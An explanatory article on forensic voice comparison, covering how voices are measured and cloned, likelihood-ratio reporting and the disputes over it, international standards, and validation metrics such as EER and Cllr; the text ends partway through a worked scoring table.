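# The reliability of forensic voice attribution in the age of voice cloning

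## How voices are compared, and how they are cloned

Forensic voice comparison, also called forensic speaker comparison, examines two recordings to assess whether the same person speaks on both. The speaker on the questioned recording is in dispute, while both sides accept who is speaking on the known recording. If a shopkeeper finds a threatening voicemail and the police later record an interview with a suspect, the voicemail is the questioned recording and the interview is the known one. The examiner's job is to tell the court how strongly the comparison supports the view that the suspect, rather than somebody else, left the message.

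Until a few years ago, "somebody else" meant another person who happened to sound similar. In voice cloning, a machine produces new speech in a particular person's voice. A recording may therefore be in the suspect's voice even though nobody spoke the words, a possibility that examiners rarely had to consider before.

### What a voice carries

A voice depends partly on anatomy. The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate at a rate that depends largely on their length, and listeners hear this rate, the fundamental frequency, as pitch. The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The resulting peaks in the spectrum, called formants, depend on the length of the vocal tract, among other things. Much of the rest is habit: accent, speed, melody, where a person pauses and whether they say "um" or "uh". OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024),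 an overview of methods from the US organisation that drafts forensic-science standards, notes that the first two formants also distinguish one vowel from another, so measurements of them depend on both who is talking and what they are saying.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of some eighty years of research, found that one person's voice varies on every time scale. Emotion alters pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. People in a flight simulator spoke louder and at a higher pitch as their mental load rose. Tiredness, dehydration and respiratory infections also change the voice, and people talk differently in a noisy room or to a baby. Even a settled adult accent can drift over decades. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels in her Christmas broadcasts moved towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and about 1970. Speakers can also disguise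 their voices with falsetto, a whisper or a put-on accent, though anatomy and long habit limit how far the disguise can go.

Equipment also changes how a voice sounds. A traditional telephone line passes roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the hiss of an "s" and distorts the lowest formant of vowels such as "ee" and "oo" (Morrison and Enzinger, *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, 2019). In the shopkeeper's case, the voicemail is short, angry and compressed by a mobile network, while the interview is long, guarded and recorded by a microphone across a table. These differences alone can make recordings of the same man look as if they came from different speakers.

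Each person's voice varies from one occasion to the next, and its range overlaps with those of similar speakers. A measurement separates people only if it varies much more from person to person than it does within one person. A shared feature is also weak evidence if it is common. If the voicemail and the interview both have an average pitch of 120 hertz, which is ordinary for a man, many other men remain candidates, whereas an unusual lisp in both would narrow the field. Examiners therefore have to weigh how similar the recordings are against how typical the voice is of the relevant population, meaning the other people who could have left the message if the suspect did not. The likelihood ratio expresses the result as a number.

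### Listening, looking and measuring

Morrison and Enzinger sort the methods into four approaches (auditory, spectrographic, acoustic-phonetic and automatic), and many laboratories combine two or more.

In the auditory approach, a trained examiner listens to pronunciation, intonation, speaking rate, voice quality and choice of words, then judges whether the differences between recordings are of the kind one person produces on different days. A clear mismatch in accent is strong evidence against a common speaker, and more informative than a match, because few people command two regional accents. Perhaps most examiners who use this approach listen only to the two recordings in the case, so they have no check on their own judgement. In a better design, called blind grouping, a colleague cuts the recordings into pieces, mixes in pieces from similar-sounding strangers and gives the examiner the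 full set without labels. The examiner sorts the pieces by speaker, and any mistakes with the strangers' pieces show how far to trust the rest of the sorting.

In the spectrographic approach, an examiner looks for visual resemblances between spectrograms of the same words. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time running across, frequency running up and darkness showing energy. Lawrence Kersta of Bell Telephone Laboratories promoted the method in 1962 under the name "voiceprint" and reported 99.65 per cent correct identifications. But his test used isolated words from recordings of the same period, and the right speaker was always among the candidates, unlike in a criminal case. The fingerprint analogy was also wrong, because a spectrogram shows a single utterance rather than a stable piece of anatomy, and the same man saying the same word tomorrow will produce a different picture.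 The US National Research Council urged great caution in 1979, and OSAC now describes voiceprinting as discredited.

Acoustic-phonetic examiners measure specific speech sounds in both recordings. They might mark every "ee", for example, and extract the formants with software that they supervise, often at several points in the vowel to capture how the formants change. They also measure pitch and sometimes timing. Some examiners then plot the measurements and judge by eye how far the two sets overlap. Others enter them into a statistical model, along with measurements from other speakers, and calculate the strength of the evidence.

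### The automatic approach, step by step

Automatic systems come from engineering, where the typical customer is a bank checking whether a caller is the account holder. Traditional versions do not single out vowels and consonants for analysis.

The software first slices the speech into windows about 20 milliseconds long, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds. For each window it computes around 14 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which describe the overall shape of the spectrum. It then adds how fast each number is changing, and how fast that rate is changing, which makes about 42 numbers per window. Engineers call these numbers features, and thirty seconds of speech produce about 3,000 rows of them.

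A neural network then converts the rows into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice and has the same length for every recording. Engineers train the network on recordings of many people to identify who is speaking. In one widely used design, the x-vector, the early layers process short stretches of speech, a middle layer pools the results across the whole recording, and the values in a later layer form the embedding. After training, engineers use the embedding and ignore the network's guess at a name. The suspect does not have to be among the training speakers, on the assumption that whatever separates those voices will also separate his from other people's.

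Comparison is then arithmetic. The simplest score is cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b it is

score = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The system multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both lists when drawn as arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems replace this step with a statistical model, also trained on data. With either method, a raw score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, so forensic users are supposed to calibrate the scores by adjusting them until they behave as likelihood ratios.

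An embedding summarises the recording as well as the speaker. In experiments that Yang and colleagues review, x-vectors distinguished speakers well but also retained information about the words, the channel and even the duration of the speech. This is one reason why forensic use needs a human supervisor, and Morrison and Enzinger dismiss careless use of these systems as "garbage in garbage out". The supervisor has to check that the speech is long and clean enough, cut out other voices, and choose comparison data that resemble the case.

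### Who uses what

The use of these methods varies by country. An INTERPOL survey of law enforcement agencies, published in 2016, received 91 responses from 69 countries, and 44 respondents had some capability to compare voices. Many used several methods. According to Morrison and Enzinger, 25 combined listening with acoustic measurement and a personal judgement, 21 compared spectrograms, and 20 ran an automatic system under human supervision. Supervised automatic systems were most popular in North America, and listening plus measurement was most popular in Europe. Spectrograms, which the National Research Council had warned about more than thirty years earlier, were most popular in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America.

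Some forensic laboratories also still use the old vocabulary. Yang and colleagues found that Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science offered "individual identification by voiceprint", and that the state forensic laboratories of Maharashtra, in India, described the voice as "akin to a fingerprint". Chinese official standards avoid the phrase "voiceprint identification", but under the Ministry of Public Security's standard, examiners still compare "voiceprint features" by ear and on spectrograms, and choose one of five verdicts, from same speaker to exclusion. In the United States, neither the federal rules of evidence nor OSAC prescribes a method.

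*International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons* (Gold and French, 2019) reports a survey of 39 practitioners in 23 countries, completed in 2017. Automatic systems were used by 41.2 per cent of respondents, up from 17 per cent in the same researchers' 2011 survey, and every user combined them with human analysis. Of the 14 users, six did not test their system under conditions like those of casework, and six did not calibrate it. Practitioners also disagreed on how much speech is enough. Among those who vetted recordings before starting, more than half set no minimum length, and the others set minimums ranging from 7 to 30 seconds. Nearly all the practitioners who vetted recordings turned some cases away, on average about a fifth.

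Gold and French recruited mainly through professional associations and European laboratory networks, so their results probably make the field look better than it is. Nobody in their 2011 survey mentioned spectrograms, while almost half of the capable agencies in the INTERPOL survey used them. The figures are also old, and automatic systems have probably become more common since 2017, given how fast they were spreading before.

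### How a machine copies a voice

Cloning can use the same kind of list of numbers that summarises a voice for comparison. A speech generator takes the list as input and produces speech in that voice.

Text-to-speech cloning starts from written words. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a current system that the team released for anyone to download. Its tokenizer turns recorded speech into a sequence of codes. One version uses 12.5 steps per second and 16 codes per step, the first for content and the others for acoustic detail. A language model, related to the ones behind chatbots, predicts the codes for a new sentence step by step from the text and a sample of the target voice. A decoder then turns the codes into sound. The user can supply a clip alone, which the software reduces to a speaker embedding, or a clip with its transcript, in which case the model continues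 in the manner of the clip.

Cloning copies some features of a voice better than others. The Qwen Team recommend using the clip with its transcript to preserve prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. But when Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared this method with using the embedding alone on four kinds of English speech, in *Beyond the Benchmark*, the embedding alone gave closer prosody in every case. The transcript method was better at copying timbre, the colour of a voice, when the sample was clean. As a group, the clones matched the pitch of real speakers, but each clone's pitch differed from that of the person it copied. The clones also lacked the breathing and background noises of real recordings.

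Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. In the usual procedure, described in *Expose Your Disguise* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the software separates what the talker says from the sound of the talker's voice, swaps in the target's voice characteristics, and rebuilds the audio. The result keeps the talker's rhythm and emotion, so it sounds more natural than speech generated from text alone. Streaming versions now add less than a tenth of a second of delay, short enough for a live telephone call. "Zero-shot" conversion, as *SynthVC* (2025) defines it, needs only one short utterance from a target whose voice was not used in training.

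A partial spoof changes a small part of a genuine recording. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician's "I won the election" turned into "I stole the election". The cruder method generates the new word in the speaker's voice and pastes it in, which tends to leave audible or measurable discontinuities at the joins. Newer editors generate the word to fit the sound on both sides of the gap. Some also pass the whole recording through an encoder and decoder, which alters the signal even where the words are unchanged. *Unifying Speech Editing Detection and Content Localization via Prior-Enhanced Audio LLMs* (2026) also covers deletion, and removing one "not" can be worse for a suspect than any insertion. Partial spoofs are particularly difficult for automatic comparison because the embedding pools the whole recording, most of which is the real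 speaker.

As for how much speech a cloner needs, the Qwen Team advertise cloning from three seconds, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) puts the range for modern systems at 3 to 10 seconds. An ordinary voicemail greeting is long enough. Longer samples help, but by how much depends on the system:

- In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), ratings of similarity to the real speaker rose only from 3.87 to 4.03 as the sample grew from 2 to 8 seconds, and nearly all of the gain came by 6 seconds.
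- *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system, went from a similarity score of 0.56 with 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a full minute it broke down and produced garbled speech.
- *RSE-TTS* (2026) improved from 0.378 with about 3 seconds to 0.569 with 24, averaged over 30 speakers. Even that may understate the cost of a short sample, because the system also received an embedding from the full 24 seconds in every condition.

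Similarity scores are not comparable from one system to another, but the systems can all produce a usable clone from a few seconds of speech, and a longer sample can produce a closer one. The sample does not have to be clean. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reached similarity scores of about 76 per cent from noisy real-world samples and 74 per cent from echoing ones.

Similarity in this literature usually means the cosine between two speaker embeddings. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank about twenty cloning systems. Developers of cloning software are thus competing to raise the same kind of score that an automatic comparison system produces.

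### Four questions in one

The question "Whose voice is it?" combines four questions: who the recording sounds like, who spoke, whether a machine made the speech, and who made or ordered the recording. Before voice cloning, the answer to the first, second and fourth was usually the same person. Here are some ways the shopkeeper's voicemail could have been made, all consistent with a close match to the suspect's interview.

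| What happened | Sounds like | Who spoke | Machine-made? | Who made or ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect left the message | Suspect | Suspect | No | Suspect |
| His brother, who sounds like him, left it | Suspect | Brother | No | Brother |
| A rival typed the threat into a text-to-speech clone | Suspect | Nobody | Yes | Rival |
| A rival spoke the threat through voice conversion | Suspect | Rival | Yes | Rival |
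| A rival changed two words in a harmless message | Suspect | Suspect, except for the two words | In part | Rival |
| The suspect typed the threat into a clone of his own voice | Suspect | Nobody | Yes | Suspect |

Voice comparison assesses whom a recording sounds like. Examiners have always had to infer from this who spoke, and they did so by considering other people who might sound similar, such as a brother. Voice cloning adds another possibility, that a rival used a laptop to imitate the person's voice. Yang and colleagues argue that a close match can show that two recordings share properties of a speaker without showing how those properties got into the questioned one.

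A cloned voice may have no speaker to identify, because text-to-speech generates speech from text. Voice conversion alters a real person's speech, and traces of that person's voice survive in the output. *Expose Your Disguise* reports up to 91 per cent accuracy in identifying the original speaker across seven conversion methods, whereas an earlier tool fell below 10 per cent on methods outside its training. Naming the speaker still requires a database that already holds a sample of their voice, so the technique would not help police identify someone they had never recorded.

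Determining whether a machine made the speech requires different tests from those used to compare speakers. Identifying who made or ordered the recording depends mostly on evidence from accounts, devices and payments. Proof that the voicemail is synthetic would not clear the suspect, because he could have cloned his own voice.

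## The likelihood ratio and the dispute over how to report results

The likelihood ratio (LR) weighs similarity against typicality by dividing one probability by another:

LR = p(E | same speaker) / p(E | different speaker from the relevant population)

E is the evidence, which is what the examiner heard or measured. The letter p stands for probability and the vertical bar means "if". The top line is the probability of the evidence if the suspect left the message, and the bottom line is its probability if some other member of the relevant population did. An LR of 1 supports neither explanation. Values above 1 favour the same speaker and values below 1 favour a different one, so an LR of 1/1,000 is as strong against the suspect being the speaker as an LR of 1,000 is in favour.

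### Similarity and typicality

The top line measures similarity and the bottom line measures typicality. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caller whistles his "s" and the suspect does the same in nine recordings out of ten, so the top line is 0.9. If 45 per cent of comparable men whistle their "s", the LR is 0.9 / 0.45 = 2, which is very weak evidence. If only nine in a thousand do, the LR is 0.9 / 0.009 = 100. The two recordings are equally similar in both cases, but the second LR is higher because fewer other men would fit.

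The same reasoning works for measurements. Morrison and Enzinger simulate a known speaker, a population of men and a questioned voice with an average pitch of 99 hertz, and get an LR of 3.12. They then change only the population's average pitch. Raising it by 10 hertz makes 99 hertz more unusual and increases the LR to 6.68. Lowering it by 10 hertz reduces the LR to 1.88.

### From the ratio to the odds

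The LR does not give the probability that the suspect spoke. To get there, a juror also needs a view of the case before hearing the voice evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins the two:

prior odds × LR = posterior odds

If 1,000 other men could have left the voicemail and nothing else yet points to the suspect, the prior odds that he left it are 1 to 1,000. With an LR of 100, the posterior odds are 1/1,000 × 100, or 1 to 10, which is a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Counting the men who match gives about the same answer. Nine in every thousand men whistle their "s", so about nine of the 1,000 others would match, and the suspect is one candidate among roughly ten.

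Concluding from "100 times more probable" that the suspect is 99 per cent certain to be the caller is the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposed conditional. It confuses the probability of the evidence if he spoke with the probability that he spoke, given the evidence. The 99 per cent figure would be right only if the odds had been even before anyone compared the voices, and in this case it is about eleven times too high.

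The defence can make the opposite mistake by dismissing the comparison because nine other men match, even though it has narrowed the field from about a thousand men to about ten. If independent evidence with an LR of 50 links the suspect to the phone, the odds that he made the call become 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, gives experts a standard warning to put in their reports. The warning is that strong support for one proposition over another does not by itself make that proposition the more likely one, because its likelihood also depends on evidence the expert has not seen.

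### Verdicts and probabilities

Many examiners report something other than an LR. The simplest alternative has three outcomes: identification, exclusion and inconclusive. People can follow it without knowing statistics, testers can mark each answer right or wrong, and some exclusions really are clear-cut. According to Morrison and Enzinger, 22 of the 44 agencies able to compare voices in INTERPOL's 2016 survey used this format, but OSAC describes a same-or-different decision as arguably the least common framework. How common it is probably depends on which practitioners are asked, since only 2 of the 35 in Gold and French's 2011 survey, which drew heavily on professional phoneticians, gave conclusions of this type.

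An examiner who declares an identification is claiming a probability of 100 per cent, which no alibi, however good, can outweigh. The examiner is also making a decision that belongs to the jury. John Baldwin, a British phonetician of the 1980s, used to testify that identity was "beyond reasonable doubt" (French, 2017, *A Developmental History of Forensic Speaker Comparison in the UK*).

Around 1990 most British practitioners moved to scales of probability. French's scale ran from "rather more likely than not" through "probable" and "highly probable" to "satisfied" that the speakers were the same, with corresponding levels for different speakers. The best argument for such a scale is that it addresses the question the jury has to decide while letting the expert admit doubt. In the 2011 survey, 14 of the 35 respondents used this format, more than used any other.

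But a probability that the suspect spoke is a posterior probability, and nobody can calculate one without prior odds. Two examiners who agree on everything about the recordings and arrive at an LR of 100 will report 9 per cent if they start from odds of 1 to 1,000 and 99 per cent if they start from even odds. If an examiner instead takes the prior from the police file, the jury will count the same evidence twice, once when the police present it and again as part of the expert's opinion. French, who used such a scale for years, now accepts that it was illogical and favoured the prosecution. If a handful of people share a rare set of features, being one of them does not make the suspect "highly probably" the speaker on the tape.

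### The UK Position Statement and its critics

The push for change in Britain began with *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), in which the Court of Appeal ruled against a way of presenting DNA matches that gave them undue weight. Some phoneticians realised that their own scales for reporting conclusions had the same fault. French and Harrison (2007) set out a replacement in *Position Statement concerning use of impressionistic likelihood terms in forensic speaker comparison*. They sent the statement to every practising forensic speech scientist in the UK and to interested academics, and all but one signed.

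Under the new method, the examiner first decided whether the recordings were consistent with having come from one speaker, answering yes, no or no opinion. After a yes, the examiner rated how distinctive the shared features were on five levels, from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive". A report might find the voicemail consistent with the suspect's voice and the shared features highly distinctive. The examiner no longer identified anybody and did not need prior odds or population statistics, few of which existed. French and Harrison considered the framework conceptually identical to the way scientists now report DNA evidence.

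Rose and Morrison, then at the Australian National University, disagreed. Their 2009 paper, *A response to the UK Position Statement on forensic speaker comparison*, identified what became known as the cliff-edge effect. As a suspect's voice becomes gradually less like the caller's, the recordings at first remain "consistent" and the report stays equally damning, because in the second stage the expert assesses only how unusual the shared features are. Then one more small difference changes the first-stage result to "not consistent", and the same expert may declare that two different people spoke. An LR would instead fall gradually as the differences grew.

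Morrison and Enzinger also object that consistency and distinctiveness are on different scales, so a juror cannot divide one by the other or combine the result with the rest of the evidence. They add that an examiner who answered "not consistent" could go on to state a degree of confidence that the speakers differed, which reintroduced posterior probabilities.

The British side replied in *The UK position statement on forensic speaker comparison* (French, Nolan and colleagues, 2010) that analysts had to judge distinctiveness from experience and general linguistic knowledge. They argued that nobody could ever collect figures for every feature in every variety of a language, and that any such figures would soon go out of date as speech changed.

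French has since conceded the point about logic, that an expert should compare two probabilities. His laboratory dropped the framework in January 2015, largely because its yes-or-no first stage left no room for degrees of similarity, and moved to LRs expressed in words. Other UK phoneticians followed. But French still believes that phoneticians who work by ear and acoustic measurement will never be able to give fully numerical conclusions, because there are too many features and they vary too much with region, class and ethnicity.

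### Ratios in words

A verbal LR states in words, without a calculation, how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than the other. British phoneticians adopted a scale in 2015 on which support for one hypothesis runs from "limited" through "moderate", "moderately strong", "strong" and "very strong" to "extremely strong". Each level has a matching sentence; "strong support", for instance, means that the results are "much" more probable under that hypothesis. Forensic scientists in many fields use the same scale, so English courts already know it. It also suits evidence such as an odd hesitation or a tense voice quality, for which nobody has population data.

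The Regulator's guidance contains a newer scale for cases in which some data exist but not enough for a precise figure:

| Size of the LR | Expert's wording |
|---|---|
| about 1 to 3 | no more probable; the findings do not help |
| 3 to 10 | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | very much more probable |

Experts as well as jurors can use verbal expressions of strength loosely, though. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* compares the phrases that face examiners chose with LRs calculated from their collective performance. For one pair of photographs, most examiners reported "strong support" for the same person, a phrase that the paper associates with LRs of 10,000 and above. The calculated LR was about 27, which corresponds to only "more probable" in the Regulator's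 table. The study concerned faces rather than voices, but the phoneticians' scale depends on the same kind of judgement, and French cites research in which experienced UK practitioners gave differing estimates of how common particular speech features are.

An expert relying only on experience must also use the Regulator's wording, and must say that other experts would probably differ. Nobody may then convert the phrase into a number. That rule is sensible, but it means that "much more probable" can describe either a ratio in the hundreds or one person's recollection of past cases, and a juror has to read the explanation to find out which.

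### Objections to a number

The numerical LR has the clearest meaning of all the formats because it is the number by which readers multiply their prior odds. Testers can also check how well a laboratory has calibrated its numbers. Even so, only 4 of the 35 respondents in 2011 and 10 of INTERPOL's 44 agencies used it. Critics object to, among other things, the choice of comparison group and the way jurors interpret the result.

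The LR can change completely depending on who counts as "somebody else". Compared with men in general, the suspect's whistled "s" gave an LR of 100. If he says that his brother left the message, and the brother whistles his "s" just as often, the same feature gives 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. When a suspect stays silent, the Regulator tells experts to choose an alternative account for the defence, state it openly and offer to redo the evaluation if the defence supplies its own. A bare denial ("it wasn't him") tends to raise the LR, and the report should also mention that.

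A subtler dispute concerns what the expert may assume about the caller. Morrison and Enzinger define the relevant population by whatever is obvious on the recording and unlikely to be disputed, usually sex, language and broad accent. Hicks, Biedermann and colleagues (2017), in *Reply to Morrison et al. (2016) Refining the relevant population*, defend a stricter separation, treating whatever the examiner learns from the questioned recording as evidence and keeping it out of the propositions.

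Suppose that the crime took place on an island with 101 inhabitants, where half of the people other than the suspect are men, and that the caller is plainly male. An expert who compares the suspect only with men gets an LR of 5. The jurors start with odds of 1 to 100 that the suspect is the caller, move to 1 to 50 when they hear a man's voice, and reach 1 to 10 after the expert's evidence. An expert who compares the suspect with everyone gets an LR of 10, which takes the jurors straight from their starting odds to 1 to 10. Both methods are sound, but if the jurors allow for the caller's sex and then apply the second expert's LR, they count his sex twice and reach 1 to 5, double the correct odds. Telling the court which population was used therefore matters more than which one the expert chooses.

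Neither route allows for the possibility that a machine produced the voice. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* points out that the propositions in a pair must exclude each other but need not cover every possibility. A cloned voice needs a third proposition.

**A likelihood ratio can look precise even when the data behind it are weak.** In Morrison and Enzinger's simulation, the LR for the voice at 99 hertz changes with how the same pitch measurements are modelled. It is 5.45 when they are sorted into bands 10 hertz wide, 3.57 with bands of 5 hertz, 3.00 with bands of 1 hertz, and 3.12, the figure quoted earlier, with a smooth bell curve. The LR varies this much even with a single feature, measured on 100 recordings of the suspect and 1,000 of other men. Any police force is likely to have far less of the suspect's speech.

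An examiner who combines several features also needs to know how strongly they are correlated. If one man in ten has each of two traits and the traits are unrelated, one in a hundred has both. If the traits always occur together, one in ten has both, and multiplying two LRs of 10 would overstate the evidence tenfold. French notes that nobody knows how strongly most speech features are correlated.

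The usual reply is that the precision of the report should match the quality of the data. Under the Regulator's guidance, an expert with a large, relevant dataset gives the likelihood ratio to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. With limited data, the expert gives only the order of magnitude, and with no data, the expert expresses it only in words.

Simple calculations can also help check a judgement. *Exploration of Simple Methods of Likelihood Ratio Calculation in Forensic Voice Comparison*, by Jessen, Braun and Menges, tested such methods for Germany's federal police on intercepted telephone calls involving 22 men. Taking the difference between speakers' average formants and applying a standard statistical adjustment gave an equal error rate of 20 per cent, meaning that false matches and missed matches each occurred a fifth of the time at the threshold where they were equally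 common. The best version of a much more complex model had a rate of about 19 per cent. On cleaner laboratory speech, the complex model's rate was about 11 per cent, against 23 for the simple method. The results suggest that a rough calculation may lose little accuracy on messy case recordings, though the paper does not suggest that laboratories should replace good models with subtraction. An error rate of one in five also shows how little formants alone can prove.

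Supporters of the LR disagree about the role of expert judgement. Some accept a value that an expert assigns from experience. Morrison and Enzinger argue for basing the LR on relevant data, measurements and statistical models, and *A response to Busey & Klutzke (2022)* (2023) denies that Morrison ever argued for subjective assignment.

**Whose ratio is it?** Two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have made the deepest objection. Iyer and Lund (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that Bayes' rule tells a person how to update their own beliefs, using their own probabilities:

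juror's prior odds × juror's LR = juror's posterior odds

In court, the juror supplies the prior odds and the expert supplies the LR. Bayesian decision theory does not require the juror to adopt a ratio based on someone else's choice of population, data and model. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, add that few textbooks explain what the recipient of an expert's LR should do with it.

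As a remedy, they propose that an expert lay out a "lattice" of assumptions, ordered from those almost anyone would grant to those only some would, and calculate the LR under each plausible set. The results form an "uncertainty pyramid", with a wide range of LRs at the base and a narrower one further up, as the reader accepts more assumptions. In the pitch example, the expert would tell the court that the LR lies between 3.00 and 5.45, and explain why.

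The argument drew sharp replies. In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence: A closer look"*, Gittelson and colleagues (2018) wrote that it rests on a misunderstanding, since everyone already agrees that a decision maker should not accept an expert's LR without further thought. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) objected to treating the LR as only one possible tool among several. Their position is based on a result by the statistician I. J. Good, which assumes that the value of evidence depends only on its probability under each of two hypotheses. If the result of an irrelevant coin toss is added to the evidence, both probabilities halve, but the value of the evidence should stay the same. Only a measure that depends on the ratio of the two probabilities meets this requirement.

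Good's argument establishes the form of the answer but not whose probabilities should go into it, which was the complaint. In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to, because neither wants jurors to accept the number uncritically, and an expert can largely satisfy both by showing how much the LR changes under other reasonable assumptions. An expert who reports in words should give the court the same information.

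Judges have been wary of likelihood ratios. The leading English case, *R v T* (2010), concerned a shoe print in a murder trial. The examiner had reported "moderate" scientific support for the view that the defendant's trainers made the mark. In notes the jury never saw, he had multiplied 5 for the sole pattern, 10 for the size, 2 for the wear and 1 for the damage to get a likelihood ratio of 100. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. It held that the figures for how many such shoes were in circulation were too uncertain to support a formula, and that experts should use such formulas only for DNA and perhaps other fields with a firm statistical base.

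Forensic statisticians replied that the court had confused the LR, which is for the expert to assess, with Bayes' rule, which concerns the jury's beliefs. They added that an expert who gives up the formula still has to judge how common the shoes are, but now does so without showing how. The second point is hard to answer, but the court had a stronger case on disclosure, because the defence cannot challenge a calculation it has never seen. Five years later, in *R v Slade*, the same court doubted that a jury could interpret the statistical output of an automatic voice comparison system at all.

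**Jurors do struggle with likelihood ratios.** William Thompson and Eryn Newman (2015) gave 541 people online a case with either DNA or shoe-print evidence and varied how the expert explained its strength. With DNA, stronger evidence led to more guilty verdicts in every format. With shoe prints, it did so only when the expert gave the probability of a chance match, not when the expert gave a likelihood ratio in numbers or its verbal equivalent. The prosecutor's fallacy was common. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013) found that people changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule requires. When the evidence weakly supported guilt, many became less inclined to convict, especially if the expert described its strength in words.

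Neither experiment involved voices, and the participants read summaries instead of sitting through a trial and deliberating as a jury. The findings still don't support an objection to reporting numbers, because the verbal version did no better with shoe prints and somewhat worse with weak evidence.

### What the standards ask for

By 2022 most of the statistical establishment supported the LR. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, lists the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the national forensic bodies of several countries among its supporters. The rules that apply to laboratories are less uniform.

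The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) goes furthest in requiring the LR. Its 2015 guideline requires scientists to weigh their findings against competing propositions and express the strength of the evidence as an LR. According to *Current state*, a 2026 review of how scientists report DNA findings, they must also put numbers on the probabilities, and if they cannot assign an LR, they should not assess the strength of the evidence at all. Read strictly, this would rule out much of what phoneticians do by ear. But ENFSI's 2022 manual for phonetic voice comparison is more flexible. According to Yang and colleagues, it acknowledges that no scale of conclusions is used universally and that the choice of method depends partly on local law.

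The US forensic standards body OSAC describes five frameworks (binary decisions, probability scales, likelihood ratios, the UK Position Statement and support statements) but recommends none. American examiners are therefore still free to report a posterior probability, a format that Peter French abandoned as fallacious.

Chinese examiners report verdicts. The Ministry of Public Security's 2017 standard has five: same speaker, "towards" same speaker, inconclusive, "towards" exclusion, and exclusion. The Ministry of Justice's 2021 standard keeps broadly similar conclusions but drops the 2017 standard's specific requirements for how many syllables and formants must agree or differ. Neither standard is built around the LR, although Chinese researchers have developed LR methods with population data and validation, and have published criticism of the older approach.

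The international standard ISO 21043 applies to every forensic discipline. Its part on interpretation, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers opinions from both human judgement and statistical models. It recognises LRs and categorical opinions, in numbers or in words, and its sample scales of opinion are for information only. It requires laboratories to have documented methods of interpretation that suit their purpose ("shall"), but only recommends that validation studies support those methods ("should"). *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives instructions for laboratories that want to meet the standard and also use validated, calibrated LRs.

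ISO 21043 has already replaced some competing advice. In 2025 the European co-operation for Accreditation, whose members accredit laboratories, issued guidance on expert opinions that Morrison and dozens of other forensic scientists and lawyers considered wrong for forensic work. Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026) report in an addendum to their original protest that, after meeting some of these critics, the organisation deleted the guidance's two forensic examples and referred readers to the interpretation and reporting parts of ISO 21043.

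## How accurate forensic voice comparison is

A voice comparison method can go wrong by confusing speakers, or by producing a likelihood ratio (LR) that is too large or too small. Researchers call the ability to tell speakers apart discrimination, and the ability to produce ratios of the right size calibration. In a well-calibrated system, an LR of about 100 comes up about a hundred times as often for pairs of recordings from the same speaker as for pairs from different speakers. Both abilities depend on the recordings, so a system that does well on long, clean interviews may do badly on the shopkeeper's short, angry voicemail.

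Validation is the way to find out how accurate a forensic voice comparison system is. A tester gives the system pairs of recordings of known origin, withholds the answers, and then compares the system's output with them. The result is useful in a case only if the test pairs resemble the recordings in that case.

### Two ways to score a system

The equal error rate (EER) measures discrimination, which is how well a system distinguishes same-speaker pairs of recordings from different-speaker pairs. The tester classifies every pair that scores above a threshold as the same speaker. Raising the threshold reduces the share of different-speaker pairs accepted (false acceptances) but increases the share of same-speaker pairs rejected (false rejections). The EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two shares are equal.

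The EER does not reveal bad calibration, because the tester sets the threshold after seeing the scores. Suppose a software fault multiplies every LR by 1,000. The pairs stay in the same order, so the tester raises the threshold and gets the same EER. In court, though, the expert would report an LR of 1,000 for recordings that support neither side. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) make a related objection in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*: counting right and wrong decisions treats an LR of 2 the same as an LR of 2,000, although the larger one should influence a court far more.

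Forensic researchers therefore prefer the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which gives every test pair a penalty:

same-speaker pair: penalty = log₂(1 + 1/LR)

different-speaker pair: penalty = log₂(1 + LR)

Cllr = ½ × (average same-speaker penalty + average different-speaker penalty)

The table shows two invented systems, each tested on the same four pairs. Both get the second pair wrong.

| Pair | Cautious system's LR | Penalty | Bold system's LR | Penalty |
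|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 10 | 0.14 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Same speaker | 1/2 | 1.58 | 1/1,000 | 9.97 |
| Different speakers | 1/10 | 0.14 | 1/1,000 | 0.001 |
| Different speakers | 1/10 | 0.14 | 1/1,000 | 0.001 |
| **Cllr** | | **0.50** | | **2.49** |

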